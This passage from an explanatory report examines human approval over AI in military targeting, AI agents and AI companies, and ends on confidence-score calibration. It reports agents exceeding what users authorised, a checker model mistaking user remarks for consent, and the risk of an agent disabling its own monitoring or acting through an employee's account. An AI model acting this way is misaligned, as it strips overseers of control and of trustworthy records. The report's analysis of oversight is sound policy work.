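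The chair also explained that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Otherwise a manufacturer could avoid the rules by calling an autonomous weapon a surveillance drone.

### A report that everyone could accept

The group formally adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, a date that EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) also gives. But the chair recommended that delegates "stop the clock" that evening, and the closed talks ran until about three the next morning.

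Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) credits the report with affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but also lists what Russia, the US and others weakened. The final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In the chair's summary, the remaining requirement was that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

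The loss of predictability and reliability matters for anyone who authorises strikes in advance. Lind can look at the target when she approves a single strike, but when she permits two hours of strikes, she relies almost entirely on how the drones behaved in tests. She therefore needs to know how often they mistook a tractor for a tank.

The need for consensus removed content from the draft. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before adoption, the chair says that some delegations rejected the word "shall" in one paragraph because it sounded like a treaty. He thought "should" might weaken existing obligations, so he deleted the paragraph. According to Austria, it had covered manufacturing, among other things.

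### What the main parties want

Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with humanitarian law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. Under this position, Russia could call any of Lind's four arrangements human control, and no other state could cite a rule to the contrary.

Shortly before the group adopted the report, Türkiye put its reading of the text on record and said it was ready to join the consensus on that understanding. Türkiye holds that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and don't require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also holds that a system may act by itself within mission parameters that a human has authorised. Türkiye doesn't want the group's work to be a step towards a binding instrument.

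The United States also opposed a binding agreement at the review conference, according to a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS cited in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. This position fits the US directive, which already lets the Pentagon decide what level of judgement is appropriate.

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC calls for a treaty with two further limits. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The ICRC's reason is that a tank remains a military object, while the status of some other targets changes. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon, and a soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands is no longer a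 lawful target.

Even the ICRC's proposals don't require a person to approve every strike. Lind could permit attacks on any tank in the valley if she met the treaty's other conditions, but she couldn't permit attacks on any armed person there. The ICRC relies mostly on limiting the types of target to make a standing authorisation safe enough.

Some objections to these weapons would remain even if the weapons made no errors. UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls the autonomous targeting of people by machines a moral red line, and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric calls such systems morally repugnant. The working paper's argument against targeting people, by contrast, rests mainly on the risk of unlawful killings and misuse, so a weapon that reliably recognised surrender would address part of it.

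Austria, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots campaign wanted states to finish within a year. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would resolve none of the open questions.

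### Two more years

The review conference closed in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Anews reports that it gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

Counts of the states that support a treaty are large but measure different things. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations in September. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules in November. The ICRC refers to 163 states that backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, but that resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", which can also mean a non-binding text.

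The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty remained possible. She is right, and a mandate to write an instrument goes further than a mandate to discuss its elements. But the US, Russia or any other member can still block a treaty in 2028, just as it could in 2026. Supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did for the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. That would give them clearer rules, but the countries building many of the weapons might not join.

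### Nuclear launch and the example of Petrov

Governments come closer to ruling out delegating the decision to AI when the weapon is nuclear. In November 2024, the United States and China jointly stated that AI systems should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The statement makes no exception for very accurate systems, though it isn't a treaty.

A president may have only minutes to respond to a missile warning, yet the argument from speed hasn't prevailed here. One explanation is that launching on a false alarm would be a much worse mistake than waiting during a real attack. A country whose submarines would survive an attack can still retaliate if it waits, but it can't recall a missile it has launched.

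The usual example in favour of human authority is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. In 1983 a computerised early-warning system reported what looked like an American missile launch. Petrov believed the alarm was false and didn't alert his superiors. He was right, and some people credit him with saving the world. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that people who want a human in the loop presumably have someone like Petrov in mind.

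But Petrov was deciding whether to pass a warning to his superiors, not whether to launch anything. The example therefore supports keeping a sceptical person between the sensor and the person who makes the final decision, which is a different requirement from the one in the US-China statement. A government could keep that promise and still replace Petrov's post with software that sends every alarm straight to the president, who would have full authority over the launch but nobody to point out that the alarm looked wrong.

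One success also can't show how reliable officers in that position are. Another officer might have passed the alarm on, and an officer as sceptical as Petrov might have ignored a real attack.

### Lavender

In three recent cases, people had, or appear to have had, the final say over an action that AI helped prepare. The cases differ in whether the approval or the information behind it failed.

According to the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli system called Lavender identified suspected Hamas members as targets for bombing in Gaza. The outlet's central allegation, as Keating summarises it, is that early in the war military personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system's decisions, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. The Israeli military disputes this account and says that its analysts examine targets independently. The rubber-stamping and its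 contribution to the number of civilian deaths are therefore both allegations.

If the account is right, the approval failed because the reviewers didn't form their own judgement, although they could refuse a target and had reason to doubt the output. With an error rate of 10%, a reviewer who approves all of 1,000 proposals lets through 100 wrong targets. Catching half of the errors would reduce that to 50, so a real review could have saved lives even if it was far from perfect.

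If commanders knew the error rate and still expected quick approvals, they had in effect given a standing authorisation for the whole list, including its errors. The reviewers would then have been signing for each target as if the decision were theirs, when someone more senior had already made it. Blaming only the reviewers would be a mistake, and telling them to try harder wouldn't have fixed the problem.

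### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war in 2026, a US strike hit an elementary school next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, mostly children. The Pentagon announced an investigation.

Keating reports that outdated data in the targeting system was the likely cause of the deaths, and that questions remain about the role of Maven, an AI-enabled command-and-control system made by Palantir. It isn't established whether AI proposed the school as a target, or what the person who approved the strike saw.

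If outdated data was the cause, the main failure was in the information. Suppose the file still described the building as part of the base. An officer could have studied that file for an hour, weighed the risk to civilians conscientiously and still approved the strike. She would have exercised real judgement, but based on an outdated description of the building. To catch the mistake, she would have needed a source outside the file, such as a recent image of the playground.

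Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that connecting more digital systems could reduce such errors. For example, an automatic check against public sources like Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. After the strike, Palantir changed its system to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. Such checks work only if the sources are independent, because if five databases have copied the same outdated entry, their records will match despite being wrong.

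The pace of the strikes may also have contributed. US forces struck 1,000 targets that day, an average of one every 86 seconds. Several teams can work at once and prepare targets well in advance, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. But a campaign with that many targets requires a lot of checking before it starts.

### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that during the war with Iran, the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to an intelligence report, the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, but the report was "entirely false". An analyst who used AI had misidentified the cargo, and military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error. One of CNN's sources believed the incident "almost started a war".

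The account comes from CNN's sources, and the prediction of war is one source's opinion. CNN's report doesn't establish how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. That is too little evidence to call the case a textbook example of automation bias, as Keating does. The analyst may have trusted a wrong answer too readily, but he may also have asked a bad question or given the tool bad records.

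In this case the information went wrong before anyone could approve the boarding. AI hadn't proposed an operation and people were already making the decisions, so requiring a human to authorise every boarding would have changed nothing. It isn't clear that Directive 3000.09 would have helped either, since it covers weapons and this was an intelligence report.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources. When such an assessment reaches a commander, it may look like any other analyst's report. The commander would have a better chance of catching the error if the report included a note that an AI tool had identified the cargo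 and a list of the records it had used, because she could then send someone to check them before the planes took off.

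## How is human approval built into AI agents and AI companies?

The analyst who misidentified the ship's cargo needed other people to act on his report, but an AI agent may be able to act on its own through tools, which are connections to other software that let it edit files, send emails or make payments. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal. An agent that can only read a database can't delete it, even if it is completely free to make its own plans.

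### What a credential shows

An agent usually presents a credential, such as a password or a digital token, to use a tool. If a database accepts the token, the agent's account has permission for that type of operation, but a person may not have considered this particular one. The same token works whether an engineer asked for a deletion, the agent picked the wrong database, or an attacker planted instructions in a web page that the agent read.

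A credential issued for a narrow purpose is better evidence of approval than a permanent administrator's password, which doesn't show what someone approved. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside these limits. The director thereby approves that month's payroll, but not each payment in it.

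### Deleting a production database

In a hypothetical example, Omar, a developer at an online shop, asks an agent to reduce the company's storage bill. The agent finds a large production database (part of the live business, not a test copy) called orders_archive. The agent can see 60 days of logs, and nobody read the database in that time. Its credential would let it delete the database immediately.

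In a sound approval process, the agent first has to propose a specific action. "Clean up unused storage" is too vague, because Ruth, who is responsible for the databases, can't tell what will be deleted. The request has to name the database and list everything the command does. If the command also deletes the backups, nobody can undo it, so Ruth's decision is much more serious.

The permission system then compares the request with what the company has granted. Suppose the agent may delete temporary files by itself, may delete production databases only with approval, and may not touch payroll records. The request to delete orders_archive has to wait for approval. If the system can't complete the check, perhaps because the permission server is down, Bucci and Lu want it to refuse the request. IMDA recommends the same when no supervisor is reachable or when nobody has set a policy for the action.

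Omar gave the agent its task, but the request goes to Ruth because Omar has no right to delete production databases. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users shouldn't be able to give an agent greater permissions than they have. Otherwise, Omar could use the agent to get round the limits on his own account.

Ruth needs to see the effect of the deletion and the evidence for it. IMDA advises keeping such requests short and clear instead of showing the approver long logs, and suggests that companies can require a written justification for high-risk decisions. Her screen might show this record:

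| Field | Entry | Who or what supplies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | Delete orders_archive in production, with its backups | The agent |
| Scope | Needs approval from the database owner | The permission system |
| Effect | Permanent loss of 4 terabytes of order records | The database service |
| Evidence | The accounts department reads it once a quarter | A full year of access logs |
| Agent's assessment | "Safe to delete, unused" | The agent |
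| Decision | Refused: needed for tax returns | Ruth |

The agent's 60 days of logs fell between two quarterly reports, so they didn't show the accounts department using the records. Ruth refuses the deletion and suggests moving the records to cheaper storage.

If she had approved the command, her approval should have covered running it once on that database. It should also have expired soon afterwards, say after 30 minutes, because by the next morning another developer might have connected a new service to the database. If the agent found a second old database, it would have to ask again. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the AI company's coding agent, follows the same principle that a user who has approved one action has not approved a similar one later.

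Even a short expiry leaves a small gap. Bucci and Lu point out that someone may withdraw permission just as the system acts on it, and they want organisations to decide in advance whether an action already under way may finish. For a deletion, the shop could add a ten-minute delay after approval to give Ruth time to change her mind.

Finally, the system logs the command, the permission it relied on, who approved it and what happened. Bucci and Lu warn that without this record, an organisation may know that something happened but not whether anyone had permitted it. The log also has to identify the agent correctly. If the agent used Ruth's login, the log would wrongly show that Ruth had deleted the database. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity and recording whether it acts independently or for a particular user.

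### Why the agent's own assurance doesn't count

The decision field records permission, and the agent's "safe to delete" is only a recommendation. Letting the recommendation fill the field would save Ruth at the shop some time, but the deletion would be unauthorised even if the agent's assessment were correct.

The assessment is also weak evidence. The agent both proposed the deletion and called it safe because the database looked unused. If it makes 100 such requests, three of them mistaken, and calls all 100 safe, that description doesn't help Ruth find the three. The full access log can help her because it can show that a database is still in use.

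Anthropic applies this reasoning to the software that checks its coding agent's actions. The checker doesn't read the agent's messages, so the agent can't persuade it by claiming, for example, that the user had implicitly approved an action. When Anthropic included both the messages and the results returned by the agent's tools, the checker did worse on a set of cases in which agents had overstepped. Because Anthropic added both at once, the test doesn't establish how much of the decline came from the messages.

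The agent's explanation can still be useful to Ruth. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, describes complicated commands in plain language, which helps people who can't easily read the commands. But if the description and the command differ, the computer will run the command.

Agents can also instruct other agents. If Omar's agent passes the clean-up to a second agent, the second receives an instruction that looks as if it came from a user. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while it is still possible to see that the user never asked for it. For the same reason, IMDA recommends that an agent's authorisation generally not be transferable.

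### When software answers the prompt

Ruth may get one such request a month, but a developer who works with an agent all day can get hundreds. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer).

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were accepting 97% of these prompts by August 2026, up from the 93% Anthropic first reported. The company takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. It may be right, but as with the police officers in Durham, frequent agreement alone doesn't prove it. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which is more telling. They evidently do object when they have something substantial to judge, although they may reject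 a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

Many users had also turned off permission prompts. About 62% had either used a mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a second AI model, which allows or blocks actions that could do harm. It targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans on 14 August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps.

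In auto mode, no person approves each action. The user has in effect authorised in advance whatever the model lets through. Someone who turns auto mode on chose this, but someone who overlooks the notice about the new default gives the same authorisation by doing nothing, which is a weak basis for claiming that a person authorised the agent's later actions.

The checker also performed worst at judging what a user had agreed to. In Anthropic's early tests, it let through about nine of 52 real actions (17%) in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Omar's request to reduce the storage bill could cause the same error, since deleting a database does reduce the bill. The sample is small and Anthropic has since strengthened the checker, but a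 person could easily make the same mistake.

Anthropic reports that auto mode later caught far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would include deleting the shop's database. It also excludes some actions from automatic approval. The checker should never let the agent send private code or passwords to an outside party, so a user who wants this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

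OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI cautions that such a checker "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

### Which actions wait for a person

Singapore's framework is guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) dates its first version to January 2026 and its update to 20 May. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes checkpoints "at which human approval is required". The framework lets each organisation define these checkpoints, but gives deleting a database as an example of a critical step that needs approval.

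The framework also includes companies' accounts of how they control their own agents. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, sorts requests to its IT support agent by how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically check it. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. It isn't allowed to work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

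The same request to delete a production database would therefore meet quite different rules:

| Rule or product | What happens to the request |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code, earlier default | It waits for the user |
| Claude Code, auto mode | An AI model allows or blocks it |
| Tencent's CodeBuddy | It waits for the user, whose approval can then apply permanently to that command or project |
| Dayos's support agent | The agent probably may not carry it out at all |
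| IMDA's framework | The organisation should require a person's approval |

CodeBuddy's permanent approvals are convenient for a command that runs tests, since it does much the same thing every time. They are risky for a deletion command, which may be harmless when the user approves it but disastrous later. Tencent partly deals with this by having CodeBuddy ask again when an approved command looks suspicious.

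Dayos's rule is the strictest, because no employee can hastily approve a request. But Dayos could still delegate these decisions to its agent later, since it plans to reconsider them as safeguards improve. The agent's authority therefore depends on performance.

IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include payments and "sending communications". Requiring approval for every such action would be unworkable for an agent that answers 400 customer emails a day, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent's work becomes impractical at scale. One option is to set a threshold, such as requiring approval only for purchases above a certain amount. Actions below the threshold then fall under a standing authorisation, and someone has to check that an agent doesn't split a large purchase into several small ones.

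### AI-written code at the Pentagon

The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has a firmer rule for software. Its Instruction 8430.01 (Department of War, 2026) requires human review and approval of AI-generated changes to "security- or safety-critical functionality". Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed it on 31 August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

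This is more specific than Directive 3000.09, the department's rule on autonomous weapons. An AI-written change to a missile's safety lock needs a person's approval, while a strike with the same missile might go ahead under a general permission. The difference makes some sense because there is usually more time to review a code change than to respond to an incoming drone.

The instruction classes all AI-generated code as "unverified input". Developers must review and test it about as rigorously as code that a person wrote. This includes AI-written automated tests, because an agent could otherwise write a faulty login check and a test that the faulty check passes. Developers also remain fully accountable for the code.

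The rule has some weak points. Parts of the department can request exceptions to the instruction. Its paragraph on AI also doesn't require the approver to be independent of the team that used the AI, and a colleague who wants to finish the project this week may not review the work carefully. The paragraph concerns software development, so it's unclear whether it would cover an agent that deletes a database with a single command and changes no code.

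Review of AI-written code can be more than a formality, though. Leroy Mrozowski, who leads software modernisation at a US Navy research centre in Dahlgren, said in GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* that teams there reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it reaches production. This is one official's figure, and developers reject code for being badly written as well as for being dangerous. Still, it is far higher than Claude Code's 3% rejection rate for individual commands.

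### Who decides inside AI companies

AI companies have to make the same choices about their own agents, which help build the next generation of AI models. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research call the transfer of this work from staff to agents a "handoff". Their November 2026 report divides it into execution, review and decision-making.

Execution has gone furthest. By November, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 90% of the code that the company added to its codebase.

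Agents also do most of the review. Each week, Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity on its most-used internal platform. That is one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million records. People review about 50 of them, or at most one in a million. This counts only dedicated safety checks, and employees may look at far more of what their own agents produce. But these checks happen only after the agent has acted.

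The report divides decision-making into two parts. Direction-setting means choosing which questions to research and which experiments to run. Authorisation means approving "go/no-go" decisions, such as releasing a model, where a mistake would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction. Pistillo and colleagues find that people such as chief executives, chief scientists and members of safety committees still make the go/no-go decisions.

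This finding is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The report cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, and a page on safety practices that OpenAI published in September 2024. Both are the companies' own accounts of who decides, and they can't show how closely a chief executive examined an agent's analysis before approving a release. The OpenAI page is also two years old, which makes it weak evidence about current practice in a fast-moving industry.

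The report's summary also makes a stronger claim than its main text. It says companies are increasingly handing off decisions such as deployment, and its evidence is that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. But "leads" here means that the agent does most of a task from a general request while people supervise it, correct it and approve the output. The large increase therefore mainly concerns who does the work, and people could still approve every release even if an agent led every research task.

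### Decisions to keep in human hands

Pistillo and colleagues suggest a list of decisions that companies could reserve for people:

- starting a costly pre-training run, the first and largest stage of building a model
- scaling up experiments
- deploying a model inside the company or to the public
- weakening the oversight of agents
- choosing which version of a model to develop further
- approving, delaying or pausing work on safety grounds
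- retiring or replacing a model
- shutting down agents or training runs

Oversight is arguably the most important item, because an agent that can turn off its own monitoring can do other things on the list without anyone noticing. It is also easy to leave out. The report notes that the research group Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks covers decisions about experiments and computing power, but not whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

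A rule requiring approval for "scaling up experiments" needs a numeric threshold. Anthropic had around 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026, and if each asked permission to make an experiment slightly larger, the approvers would soon approve requests as automatically as Claude Code's users do. A company could instead give each agent a fixed budget of computing power and require approval to exceed it.

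It is less clear that only people should be able to order shutdowns. A training run stopped by mistake can often resume from a saved copy, whereas a dangerous run may keep doing harm until a person stops it. That favours letting software stop a run and requiring a person to restart it. However, an agent with the power to stop runs could use it against safety research. A company might therefore allow automatic stops for a few defined warning signs and leave all other shutdowns to people.

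A company's own list is also weaker than a law. If Anthropic reserved decisions about public releases for people this year, its staff could not delegate them to AI, but whoever controls the policy could take them off the list next year. Competition gives companies a reason to shorten such lists, because once agents do most of the work, waiting for people takes up a growing share of the time. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

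### What companies would have to disclose

The report proposes that AI companies make three disclosures about authorisation.

1. Which go/no-go decisions do they reserve for people?
2. How do they make sure that the people who approve these decisions form their own judgement? They could, for example, report how often staff reject proposals that contain deliberate flaws.
3. Has an AI agent ever made one of the reserved decisions anyway?

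The first is the easiest to provide but probably the least informative by itself, since a company could list every important decision and still approve whatever its agents propose. The second addresses that problem, and the trial of covertly biased agents mentioned earlier suggests that the problem is real. The third depends on good logs, because if an agent starts a training run through an employee's account, the company may sincerely report that no agent has ever started one.

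In 2026, agents from several leading AI companies went beyond what people had authorised. A disclosure rule would let governments see whether agents ever made decisions that the companies say they reserve for people.

Pistillo and colleagues wrote the report to persuade policymakers. They want a US government centre for AI standards to set up a task force and turn their proposals into a minimum standard, with independent checks on what companies report. Apollo Research has tested the automatic checkers of both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it knows these systems well, but it may benefit from a rule that increases demand for outside testing. Neither point makes the proposals wrong, but both are reasons to look at what the companies themselves have committed to.

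So far, little human approval is built into AI agents and AI companies. According to the report, Anthropic has stated that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part of its AI research that the company measured, but this is not a commitment about next year. In a November 2026 filing for its planned share sale, the company wrote that it was considering a requirement for "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of the research, but it has not yet said which decisions.

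## What does an AI system's confidence score measure?

The agent that proposed deleting Ruth's database called the deletion safe but gave no estimate of how likely that was to be true. Many AI systems give such an estimate, called a confidence score. The hospital's system reports 97% with its recommendation to stop the blood thinner, but the doctor can't interpret that number until she knows what it is the probability of.

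### What the 97% could refer to

The confidence score may concern the patient's bleeding risk. Suppose the hospital classes patients as high-risk if they have at least a 10% chance of a serious bleed within a year. The system could be 97% sure that this patient belongs in that class, even if most people in it won't have a serious bleed that year.

The 97% may instead be the probability that a doctor would stop the drug. A system trained on past orders learns to predict what doctors did. If they stopped blood thinners too readily, the system will recommend stopping them too readily, and it will appear highly accurate when the hospital compares its output with those doctors' orders.

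The number may instead be the probability that the whole recommendation is right, meaning a 97% chance that stopping the drug is better for this patient than continuing it. That is what the doctor wants to know, but it is the hardest claim to check. If the patient stops the drug and stays well, nobody can observe what would have happened if she had kept taking it.

An AI system's confidence score does not measure how a patient weighs the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed, and it does not affect who may decide.

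Confidence scores for AI agents are similarly ambiguous, since 95% could apply to the agent's next step or to the whole task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines an agent's confidence as the probability that the task will eventually succeed, given everything that has happened so far. It uses this definition because a long task can have several correct next steps, so it's often unclear what would make a single step wrong.

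### Where the number comes from

A *classifier* sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as "high risk" and "low risk". It calculates a raw score for each category, and a formula called the softmax converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest usually serves as the confidence score. For example, the softmax converts raw scores of 2 and 0 into 88% and 12%. The formula doesn't guarantee that the classifier is right 88% of the time.

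A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. That probability works as a confidence score when the whole answer is a single token, like the letter in a multiple-choice test. Longer answers are harder to score because a model can word the same answer in different ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that could name the capital of France by writing "Paris" or "It's Paris". The probability of either wording is lower than the probability that the model will give that answer in some form.

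Repeated sampling avoids this problem. Nakkiran and colleagues had models answer each question 50 times, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and used the largest group's share as the confidence score. If 45 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 90%. But this measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time also gets a high score.

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100. Anyone can do this, even when a commercial model's provider hides its internal probabilities. But the model generates this number the same way it generates any other text, and *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

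Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can also derive a confidence score from them. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) did this in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* for agents built on three fairly small models, and report that these scores predicted success better than methods based on the agents' output.

The same recommendation could get a confidence score of 97% from one of these methods and 70% from another, so the hospital needs to ask its vendor which one the system uses.

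### Calibration and how to measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the system's answer, Y is the correct answer and P̂ is the system's confidence. In other words, among all outputs with confidence p, a share p is correct. If a system gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 of them should be right.

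The most common measure of how far a system falls short is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). An analyst sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct_b − average confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and N is the total.

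Here are invented results for 1,000 of the hospital system's recommendations.

| Average confidence | Recommendations | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 97% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 7 points |

ECE = (0.2 × 5) + (0.3 × 10) + (0.5 × 7) = 7.5 percentage points.

The system is overconfident in every bin. At 97% confidence, a doctor would expect about 15 errors in 500 recommendations, but there were 50.

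The average gap can be small even when one bin has a large gap, so Guo and colleagues suggest that high-risk applications may also need to keep the largest gap small. In this example, the largest gap is 10 points. The result also depends on how the analyst sets the bin boundaries, because the errors of overconfident and underconfident outputs can cancel out within one wide bin.

A confidence score can have a calibration error of zero and still not be useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a system can be perfectly calibrated while giving the same probability every time. The hospital's system was right in 770 of the 1,000 cases. If it had reported 77% for all of them, its calibration error would have been zero, but the doctor couldn't have used the scores to decide which patients to check first.

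That depends on the score's *discrimination*, which is how well it separates correct outputs from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 50% is no better than a coin toss.

### What a calibrated 99% leaves open

Suppose a hospital chain uses a perfectly calibrated system that makes 100,000 recommendations at 99% confidence. About 1,000 of them will be wrong, but nobody can tell which ones from the score, because all 100,000 have the same score.

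Calibration also counts every error equally. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. If 990 of a system's 1,000 errors delay a dose by an hour and ten cause a stroke, its calibration is the same as if all 1,000 caused strokes.

A system can be calibrated overall but not for a particular group. Suppose a system makes one recommendation for each of 1,000 patients, all with 97% confidence, and 970 are correct. It could be right for 891 of the 900 patients with healthy kidneys, or 99%, but for only 79 of the 100 with kidney disease. A kidney specialist who relies on the 97% would expect three errors in 100 patients and get 21. The hospital would find this higher error rate only if it checked kidney patients separately, and for a rare condition it may not have enough cases to do so.

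Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If an agent has to get 100 steps right, each step is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole task succeeds is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

For the whole task to be 99% reliable, each step would have to be about 99.99% reliable.

The steps in a real task are rarely independent. An agent may notice a mistake and correct it, or misread its instructions at the start and get every later step wrong. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) argue that calibration methods designed for single answers can't handle such compounding errors. They propose calculating an agent's confidence from its whole sequence of steps.

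### When conditions change

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that modern image classifiers were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. One 110-layer network that sorted photos into 100 categories had a calibration error of 16.5 percentage points. They reduced it to 1.3 points by dividing the network's raw scores by a single number, which they chose using a separate set of photos. This method, *temperature scaling*, changes a classifier's confidence without changing its answer. For example, dividing raw scores of 2 and 0 by 2 lowers the confidence from 88% to 73%.

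This correction works if new cases resemble the ones used to choose the number. Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using 16 types of image distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. The distortions changed the image quality but not the kinds of object shown. For a temperature-scaled classifier with ten categories, the calibration error was at most 2.2 points on the best quarter of the 80 distorted versions, but at least 18 points on the worst quarter. Combining ten separately trained networks reduced the 18-point figure to 11, which is still poor.

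A hospital could cause a similar change by buying a new blood analyser or opening a ward for much older patients. The vendor's calibration figures might then no longer apply, and the hospital could find out only by collecting new outcome data.

### Calibration in language models

Some language models are very well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions, using models of widely different sizes and measuring confidence by agreement among 50 sampled answers. *Base models*, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones.

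The paper's explanation is that this training penalises miscalibration. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, it could predict its training text better by lowering that confidence, and training tends to make such easy improvements. Later training that rewards preferred answers lacks this penalty, and many of the models that went through it were overconfident.

Step-by-step reasoning also disrupted calibration in mathematics, sometimes by making models underconfident. On one set of school problems, base models' most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 samples was much lower than its accuracy.

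These findings are less reassuring for a hospital than they first appear, because the assistants organisations buy have usually had the later training. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested the confidence that 15 such models state in numbers. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training, and ran each model three times.

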